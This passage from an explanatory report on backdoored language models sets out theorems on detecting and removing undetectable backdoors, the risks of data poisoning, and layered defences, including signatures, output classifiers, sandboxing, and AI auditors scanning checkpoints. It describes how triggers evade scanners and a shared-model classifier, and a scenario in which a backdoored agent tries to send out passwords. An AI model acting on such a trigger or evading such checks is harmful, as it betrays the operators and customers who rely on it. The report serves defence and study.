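where Θ means "up to a constant factor". VC(F), the Vapnik–Chervonenkis dimension, measures how flexible the class is. It is the largest number of inputs for which F contains a function for every possible pattern of yes-or-no answers. The defender can win reliably only if ε is small compared with 1 ÷ VC(F).

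In the proof, the defender collects many small sets of random inputs, labels them with the suspicious function, and learns a new function from each set. If most of the new functions disagree with the suspicious one about the input in question, the defender raises an alarm. Each set must be small enough that it probably contains none of the inputs on which the backdoored function differs from the original.

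Suppose the VC dimension is 5 and ε is 0.001. The defender can use sets of 200 examples, each with at least an 80% chance of containing no altered answers. A function learned from a set of unaltered answers is wrong about a random new input at most 5 ÷ 201, or 2.5%, of the time. The proof guarantees that, with enough votes, the defender wins about 92.5% of the time.

This procedure takes exponential time in general, but Christiano and colleagues prove that an efficient defence exists whenever an efficient algorithm can learn the whole class from random examples. For small decision trees with uniformly random inputs, defence can be much faster than learning. A decision tree applies a series of yes-or-no tests to an input and gives an answer at a leaf. A leaf reached after k tests applies to 2^(−k) of all inputs, so if a backdoor changes the answer for very few inputs, those inputs must follow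 a long path in the original or the backdoored tree. In a tree with 1,000 leaves, fewer than one random input in a million reaches a leaf after 30 or more tests. The defender can therefore evaluate the tree once and reject the input if the path is too long.

The team also proves that no efficient defence works for the class of all circuits of polynomial size, which roughly means all programs of reasonable length. The proof assumes that one-way functions exist, and so does indistinguishability obfuscation, a way of scrambling programs so that no efficient test can tell apart two with the same behaviour. In the proof, the attacker scrambles both the original program and a version that differs only on the trigger. Even given the trigger, an efficient defender can't distinguish the two cases noticeably better than by guessing.

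### Removing a backdoor without finding it

*Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) shows that a defender can sometimes remove even an undetectable backdoor. The defence succeeds if, whatever function the attacker supplied, the repaired model is accurate on average and behaves almost exactly like a clean model that doesn't depend on the suspicious one, such as the result of honest training. This prevents the attacker from choosing the repaired model's mistakes, though it doesn't eliminate them.

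In the strongest version, the distribution of repaired models must be almost identical to that of clean models:

TV(G, G_ideal) is negligible

G is the distribution of repaired models, and G_ideal is the distribution of clean models. TV, the total variation distance, is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions assign to the same event.

The defender assumes that the suspicious model is accurate on most inputs, and can check this with a random sample. The defender also assumes that the correct answers follow a known kind of pattern, which the attacker cannot change. The theorems cover patterns close to a linear function, a polynomial, or a "Fourier-heavy" function, a category that includes shallow decision trees. They also assume that the inputs are uniformly distributed. The suspicious model can be of any kind, because the defender only submits inputs and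 reads the answers.

When the correct answers follow a linear pattern, the defender ignores the model's answer to the input in question and calculates the correct one from its answers to other inputs. Suppose the correct rule is 3x + 2 and a backdoored model answers 500 when x is 10. The defender asks about x = 2 and x = 4 and gets 8 and 14. The answer rises by 3 each time x increases by 1, so the defender predicts the correct answer for x = 10, which is 8 + (8 × 3) = 32. Some of the other answers may also be wrong, so the defender repeats this with new random points and takes the median prediction. With many input variables, the defender chooses points that lie on a line with the input in question, but each point on its own is an ordinary random input, so the attacker can't corrupt the answers to most of them without making the model visibly inaccurate.

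The linear method needs no correctly labelled examples, and the number of questions doesn't grow with the number of input variables, n. But it magnifies small errors. Its answer is guaranteed to be within δ of the clean one only if the model's ordinary answers are within δ ÷ 20n of the correct ones. With 1,000 variables, they must be 20,000 times more precise than the result. A refined method reduces this loss of precision if the errors in the true data are random. For a polynomial of degree d, the loss grows roughly as (nd²)^d, which is more than 700 billion for 1,000 variables and degree 3.

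The paper also shows that no method can work in every case. If the correct answers follow no pattern, the correct answer to one input cannot be inferred from the answers to others. Repairing the model is then essentially no easier than training a new one.

### What carries over to language models?

The black-box theorem applies fairly directly to a hosted language model. Whether the model refuses or answers is a yes-or-no function of the prompt, so a dishonest provider could make it depend on a trigger that no efficient search would find. The provider could put this rule in the software around the model without changing the weights. A customer who sees only text therefore can't rule out a backdoor by testing.

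The other negative results have less clear implications for someone who has the weights. The white-box theorem covers networks with one hidden layer and fixed random features, while developers train all the layers of a language model over many steps. Goldwasser and colleagues call their construction a proof of concept and leave open whether such a backdoor can survive further training. The theorem about circuits covers programs as complex as a language model, but it shows only that no efficient defence works for every such program. Ordinary trained models may be much easier to defend than the hardest cases. Christiano and colleagues think their scrambled construction is unlikely to arise from ordinary training, though a trained network may still be hard to understand in a looser sense.

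The guarantees for defenders don't carry over well either. The VC dimension of a neural network tends to grow with its number of parameters. If a model with 8 billion parameters had a VC dimension of 8 billion, the voting proof would guarantee 90% confidence only if the backdoor changed fewer than about one input in 1.2 trillion. A long random trigger could be that rare, but each voter would need about 240 billion labelled examples. A real attacker also chooses the trigger, which the rules of the game don't allow.

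Activation matching uses an idea similar to the one behind the proof, comparing the suspect model with a model trained to imitate it. This similarity makes the partial success of activation matching less surprising, but the theorem doesn't guarantee that the method works.

Removing a backdoor without detecting it has no obvious counterpart for refusals, because no known formula calculates the right response to one request from the responses to unrelated ones. A defender could reword a suspicious request several times and compare the answers, but these versions would still be close to the original. Goldwasser and colleagues point out that an attacker can corrupt a model's outputs for a whole neighbourhood of similar inputs without noticeably reducing its average accuracy. Rewording might remove a trigger that depends on an exact phrase, but a trigger that depends on the topic would still work.

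Their definition of success may be more useful here than their algorithms. A decision is safe from the attacker if it doesn't depend on the suspect model. Retraining the language model from scratch would achieve this but is usually too expensive. Training a separate classifier to recognise harmful requests costs much less. The classifier would make its own mistakes, but the attacker's trigger wouldn't control them unless the classifier came from the same poisoned source.

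### Could poisoned data produce an undetectable backdoor?

The attackers in the two undetectability papers write the finished function or choose the random numbers used in training, which gives them much more control than someone who only publishes web text or supplies training examples. An attacker limited to data has to rely on the developer's training process to create the backdoor.

The 2022 paper allows for data poisoning in principle but says that existing methods for finding unusual activations suggest such strategies "likely fail to be undetectable". This is a judgement the paper does not prove, and it may be too optimistic when very little of the data is poisoned, because the signal those methods use weakens as the poisoned share falls.

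A better reason for doubt is that data poisoning leaves evidence in the training data. In the white-box proof, the tester can inspect the training data but finds nothing because the data is honest. A developer whose model learned a backdoor from poisoned text has, or once had, that text. Christiano and colleagues suggest that access to the training process and dataset might make a trigger detectable even in a model that is hard to interpret. This helps the developer more than a company that downloads only the weights.

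Christiano and colleagues show that if an efficient algorithm can learn a whole class of functions from random examples, the class has an efficient defence. Functions complex enough for cryptography are often hard to learn from such examples. They cite a proof of this for a class of shallow circuits, assuming a particular number-theoretic problem is hard. A backdoor simple enough for a model to learn from poisoned data may therefore be too simple to hide from every efficient test.

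This argument is far from a proof. The theorem requires an algorithm that can learn every function in the class from random examples, whereas an attacker needs the model to learn only one rule and can choose the examples. The theorem also still assumes a random trigger. Finally, the theory covers only learning from labelled examples, but language models also learn from explanations and worked procedures.

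The backdoors that researchers have planted with poisoned data so far leave traces, including memorised triggers and distinctive activations, though existing tools often miss them. No one has proved whether an attacker who can only poison the data could remove every such trace from a language model. For now, the proofs of undetectability are most relevant to attackers who can change the weights or the training process directly, namely insiders, model publishers and hosting companies.

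## What should developers and users of a model do?

No test can rule out every backdoor, so companies also need protection that works when their tests miss one. Some measures make a backdoor harder to plant or easier to trace. Others, such as filtering the model's answers or restricting what an agent can reach, limit the harm even if nobody finds the backdoor.

Extra defences help only if they fail for different reasons. If two checks each miss 20% of backdoors and their misses are unrelated, only 4% get past both. If both look for a memorised trigger string, they may miss the same 20%. A weight scan and a network restriction are much less likely to fail for the same reason, because a backdoor that the scan misses still needs a network connection to send stolen files anywhere.

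### Signed weights and a chain of custody

A digital signature lets anyone check who approved a file and whether it has changed since. The developer computes the file's cryptographic hash and signs it with a private key, and users verify the signature with the matching public key. This is safer than publishing a hash alone, because someone who can replace a model on a website can often replace the hash next to it.

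In *Lazare, veni foras* (2026), the paper on the Lazarus attack, Microsoft's researchers recommend a signed manifest that records where a model came from, which earlier versions it derives from and what fine-tuning it has had. They point out that a signature identifies the signer but doesn't show that the model is safe. A developer who unknowingly trained on poisoned data would sign a model that contains the backdoor.

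A company should check the model's signature whenever a server loads the weights, as well as when it downloads the model, because an intruder could edit the stored file after the download. The evidence that this detects altered weights is very strong, because the check exposes an edit to a few neurons as reliably as the replacement of the whole model. It fails if the attacker has the signing key or can switch off the check.

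Microsoft was still working on signatures and automatic weight analysis for Foundry, its platform for AI applications, according to *Microsoft научилась прятать бэкдор в 10 нейронах* (2026), a Russian news report from mid-November. Its measures for Foundry also include checking where models come from, scanning the software packages they run in and admitting only trusted publishers.

### A developer training a model

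A developer needs to control who can change the training data and the checkpoints, which are saved copies of the weights. One sensible rule is to require a second person's approval and a log entry for every change. The developer should also sign the exact file that passed the final tests, so that any later edit can be detected. The people who can edit the weights shouldn't hold the signing key, because an insider with both could change the model and then sign it.

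The NSA's *AI Data Security* (2025), written jointly by six security agencies from the United States, Australia, New Zealand and the United Kingdom, gives the most detailed official advice on training data. It recommends that developers sign each original dataset, that whoever revises a dataset signs the revision, and that a signed, append-only log records every change. It also advises developers to verify the database's certificate before each training run. If the check fails, they should stop the run and audit the whole database.

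The agencies also want developers to check the hashes of data they download, and NIST recommends the same. Some public datasets are only lists of web addresses, and anyone who buys an expired domain on the list can change what developers download from it. According to the agencies, an attacker can often buy enough domains to poison a dataset for about $1,000, and in one case for $60. Checking hashes works well against replaced pages, but a page that a developer collects for the first time has no earlier hash to compare with.

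For newly collected web text, the agencies suggest trusting material only if it appears on many different sites. They advise organisations that can't examine such data properly not to use it until better safeguards exist. Requiring multiple sites would stop an attacker who controls one domain, but it might not stop one who posts the same comment on thousands of other people's pages, as in Graf and colleagues' simulation.

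Two other parts of the guidance are poorly suited to safety backdoors. The agencies suggest adding enough clean data to outnumber the poisoned examples, so that the model forgets them. Later in 2025, Souly and colleagues found that a hundredfold increase in clean fine-tuning data made little difference. The agencies also say that an abrupt change in performance is more likely to indicate an attack than a gradual one. But a safety backdoor may barely change average performance, so a developer who watches only for sudden drops would probably miss it.

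The guidance cites research showing that these poisoning attacks require few resources, but it doesn't report how much the recommended controls reduce the number of successful backdoors. The case for these controls rests mainly on ordinary computer security. Like provenance records in general, they do little against data that was already poisoned when it arrived.

Records of where training data came from and which models were trained on it are especially useful after an attack. NIST describes "poison forensics", which traces an attack on a deployed model back to the training examples that caused it. Without these records, developers might block one prompt but fail to find the poisoned data or the other models trained on it.

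### A company that offers fine-tuning

A company that fine-tunes models for customers can't rely on screening alone, as Halawi and colleagues' attack on GPT-4 showed. But the fine-tuned model stays on the company's servers, so a customer who plants a backdoor has to use it there, and the company can filter every answer and record the prompt that produced it.

The provider also has the original model, which never learned the trigger. It can send a sample of live requests to both versions and look for requests that the original refuses and the tuned model answers. The provider doesn't need to know the trigger, because the original will usually treat a triggered request as a harmful request with some odd text. If the provider compares a random 5% of requests, a customer who uses the trigger once has a 95% chance of avoiding comparison, but the chance of avoiding it every time falls to about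 8% over 50 uses.

Comparing a customer's fine-tuned model with the original won't prove that the customer planted a backdoor, because ordinary fine-tuning can also weaken refusals. The comparison also won't help much if the original model can't interpret the request. But a provider doesn't have to prove intent before suspending a model that answers requests the original would refuse.

Each fine-tuning job produces new weights, so a test passed by the previous version doesn't cover the new one. The NSA guidance calls for renewed validation whenever new data or user feedback enters a model. That should include small updates, since tens of examples have been enough to plant a safety backdoor. The provider should also keep each customer's tuned weights separate from the shared model. Conversations with a tuned model need the same checks as any other outside data before they enter the shared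 model's training set, or a backdoor in one customer's model could spread to every customer.

### A filter that reads only the answer

An output classifier is a separate model that checks an answer before the user sees it and blocks harmful text. If its only input is the answer, a trigger in the prompt can't affect it directly. The trigger may still make the language model write something harmful, but the classifier processes that text the same way whether the cause was a backdoor, a jailbreak prompt or careless fine-tuning.

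The share of triggered harmful requests that still produce a harmful answer for the user is

a × m

where a is the attack success rate and m is the share of the resulting harmful answers that the classifier misses. Suppose a backdoor works on 96.3% of requests and the classifier misses 5% of the answers. The user then receives a harmful answer to about 4.8% of triggered requests. There is also a 95% chance that the first harmful answer will set off an alarm.

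That alarm may give the operator a prompt containing the trigger, which most scanners and removal methods lack. The operator can remove parts of the prompt to find which ones set off the backdoor, and test the prompt on a clean version of the model to rule out an ordinary jailbreak. The operator can then train the model to refuse requests with that trigger, although the attacker may have planted other triggers.

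The filter works only if harmful answers are recognisable. An attacker who plants a backdoor can influence the form of the model's harmful answers as well as when it gives them, so a classifier that does well on plainly written harmful text may miss more of the backdoored model's answers. Some answers are also harmful only in the context of the question, which this kind of classifier isn't given. Including the prompt would supply that context but would also expose the classifier to text the attacker controls. A very strict filter can also block legitimate work, as Hugging Face found when commercial models refused to help investigate its July intrusion.

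Subtle flaws in code are harder to catch, because a classifier that looks for dangerous instructions is unlikely to block a login function that runs but checks passwords incorrectly. A company should treat code from the model like code from an unknown contributor, with automated tests, security analysis and review by somebody who understands the system. These checks don't depend on the trigger either, but they can miss a flaw that no test covers.

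The classifier can also have a backdoor. If a company builds its assistant and its classifier from the same downloaded model, both may respond to the same trigger, and the assistant could pass that trigger to the classifier by repeating it in its answer. In the example above, this could raise m from 5% to 100%. The classifier should come from a different developer and be trained on different data. Running it on a separate server is not enough if its weights come from the same model.

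### Limiting what an agent can do

An agent can cause harm without writing anything that looks harmful. A command to delete a folder may be routine cleaning or sabotage, depending on what is in the folder. NIST recommends treating models as "untrusted system components" and designing applications so that an attacker who controls the model's output can do less damage. This advice is sensible given how uncertain detection is. NIST calls making models robust to supply-chain attacks a "critical open problem" and says that most tested backdoor defences were for image classifiers with fixed triggers.

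Microsoft's November 2026 recommendations for agents, as Help Net Security reports them, apply the same idea through four controls. Software outside the model has to enforce each control, because a backdoored model may ignore any instruction in its prompt.

- **Least privilege** means giving the agent only the permissions its task needs. An agent that fixes bugs in one product needs access to that product's code, but not to customer records or the passwords for live servers.
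- **Sandboxing** means running the agent's code in an isolated environment. If the agent runs a destructive command, it can damage the temporary copy but not the rest of the company's systems.
- **Network limits** restrict where the environment can send or fetch data. They would stop a command that downloads an attacker's program, as in the Lazarus demonstration, unless the program was on an approved site.
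- **Human approval** makes somebody confirm high-impact actions, such as running certain commands or changing permissions, before they happen.

Human approval of an agent's actions works only if people have time to consider each one. If an agent takes 500 actions a day, reviewing each for a minute would take more than eight hours. If only 1% need approval, it takes five minutes. The company therefore has to choose which actions need approval, and an attacker may use one that doesn't.

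These controls don't protect against harm the agent can do within its normal permissions. A coding agent with access to one repository can still insert a flaw there, and an agent can still send stolen data to an approved website that accepts uploads. A company that gives an agent broad permissions because approvals are inconvenient will lose much of the benefit of these controls.

The evidence for containment comes mainly from how operating systems and networks work. A firewall blocks a forbidden connection whatever made the agent request it. Microsoft's Lazarus experiments measured whether a model predicted the attacker's command in recorded situations. The experiments didn't let triggered agents act freely, so they can't show how much harm a typical sandbox would prevent or how often companies would configure one badly.

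### Can AI agents audit the weights?

Microsoft also recommends comparing every checkpoint with its declared base model before deployment and after each update. It advises adding tests for hidden triggers and using advanced AI agents to inspect the weights. Kevin Kirkwood complained in ITPro that Microsoft gave no detection rates, false-positive rates or costs for such audits. This is true of the company's blog post, but *Lazare, veni foras* reports detection and error rates from an experiment.

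The researchers gave OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 the same 217 checkpoints to audit, 114 with Lazarus backdoors and 103 that were unedited public models. Each auditor examined one checkpoint at a time, for up to two hours, and could read the weights and run the model. It had no original version for comparison and no hint about the trigger.

| Auditor | Checkpoints | Judged edited | Judged clean | No decision |
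|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 114 edited | 83 | 0 | 31 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 103 clean | 1 | 0 | 102 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 114 edited | 64 | 47 | 3 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 103 clean | 2 | 96 | 5 |

Astra found more of the backdoors but never declared any model clean. Opus 5.5 cleared most of the clean models, but it also cleared 41% of the backdoored ones. If a buyer thought there was a 1% chance of a Lazarus backdoor, a clean verdict from Opus 5.5 would lower that only to about 0.4%. An alarm from either auditor is more informative, since together they raised only three false alarms.

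The team also built a simpler detector from measurements of the weights in the model's last feed-forward layer, based partly on what the AI auditors had looked for. On checkpoints it wasn't trained on, it caught 32 of 35 edited models and wrongly flagged 3 of 31 clean ones. A company that vets ten models a year would expect about one false alarm a year, which it could investigate. A public hub with millions of files would need a far lower false-alarm rate.

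These rates probably overstate how well either method would do against real attackers. All the edited checkpoints came from three base models and one family of edits, so the detector's test models closely resembled its training models. The backdoors made agents issue a command, and none came from poisoned data. The results also don't address Kirkwood's other objection, about attackers who design backdoors to evade the scanner.

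### From download to deployment

Suppose a software company wants a coding agent. An independent publisher has fine-tuned a well-known open-weight model and uploaded a version that scores slightly better on coding tests than the official release. The company first has to decide whether the improvement is worth trusting another supplier.

The NSA guidance says buyers should seek assurances about a model's training data and strongly consider requiring formal certification that it contains no known compromised data. The publisher of a free file may not answer such a request, and even an honest publisher's certificate wouldn't rule out poison that nobody has noticed. If the company has no strong need for the extra performance, the official release is a better choice because it removes one party who could have planted a backdoor.

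Suppose it tries the modified version anyway. The table shows what each layer could contribute.

| Layer | What it could catch | What it could miss |
|---|---|---|
| Signature and hash | A file that somebody changed after the publisher signed it | A backdoor planted before signing |
| Malware scan, including the chat template | Hostile code packaged with the model | A rule learned in the weights |
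| Comparison with the official release | Large edits to a few neurons | Broad changes from poisoned fine-tuning, or a backdoor in the official release |
| Trigger scanner | A memorised trigger with a fixed response | A topic, or a trigger the model never reproduces |
| Ordinary safety tests | General loss of refusals | A loss of refusals that needs the trigger |
| Output classifier | Recognisable harmful text | Flawed code or an ordinary-looking command |
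| Sandbox and network limits | Access to other systems and unapproved sites | Harm within the agent's permissions |
| Human approval and code review | Suspicious actions and visible flaws | Subtle flaws, or an action approved too quickly |

Now suppose the publisher poisoned the fine-tuning data. The agent normally refuses to steal passwords but obeys when the trigger is present. The signature is valid because the publisher signed the backdoored file. The malware scanner finds no hostile code, and the differences from the official release look like ordinary fine-tuning. The trigger is a topic, so the trigger scanner has no fixed string to recover. The agent refuses every harmful request in the safety tests.

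The company could run a removal method such as BEEAR as a precaution, but it couldn't confirm that the method had worked. The method would also change the weights, so the publisher's signature would no longer match. The company would have to repeat its tests and sign the new version itself.

A few months after deployment, the agent reads a web page that contains the trigger and an instruction to send the company's passwords to an outside server. The resulting command looks normal, so the output classifier lets it through. But the sandbox contains only the code the agent is working on, not the live passwords, and the network rules block the connection and record the attempt. The company now has the page that caused the attempt and can test it on the official release.

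If the page had contained an instruction to weaken a security check in the code, the access limits would not have stopped the agent from following it, because changing code is the agent's job. Automated tests or a reviewer might have found the flaw before release. Otherwise, the backdoor could have harmed the company's customers without anyone noticing.

The company should therefore decide how to use the model by considering what would happen if every earlier check had failed. It could reasonably let the modified version suggest code that a programmer reviews. Letting it publish code automatically would be much riskier, and even the official release would need restrictions for that task. If the company can't limit the model's permissions, it has a strong reason not to use the model to publish code.

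Approval should apply to one exact version in one configuration. Some attacks activate only after fine-tuning or quantisation, so the company should test the version it will run and repeat the weight comparison after every update. It also needs to review permissions when the agent gains a new tool, even if the weights stay the same. If the company keeps earlier versions with their hashes, it can compare them after an alarm, but going back to one is safe only if that version predates the backdoor.
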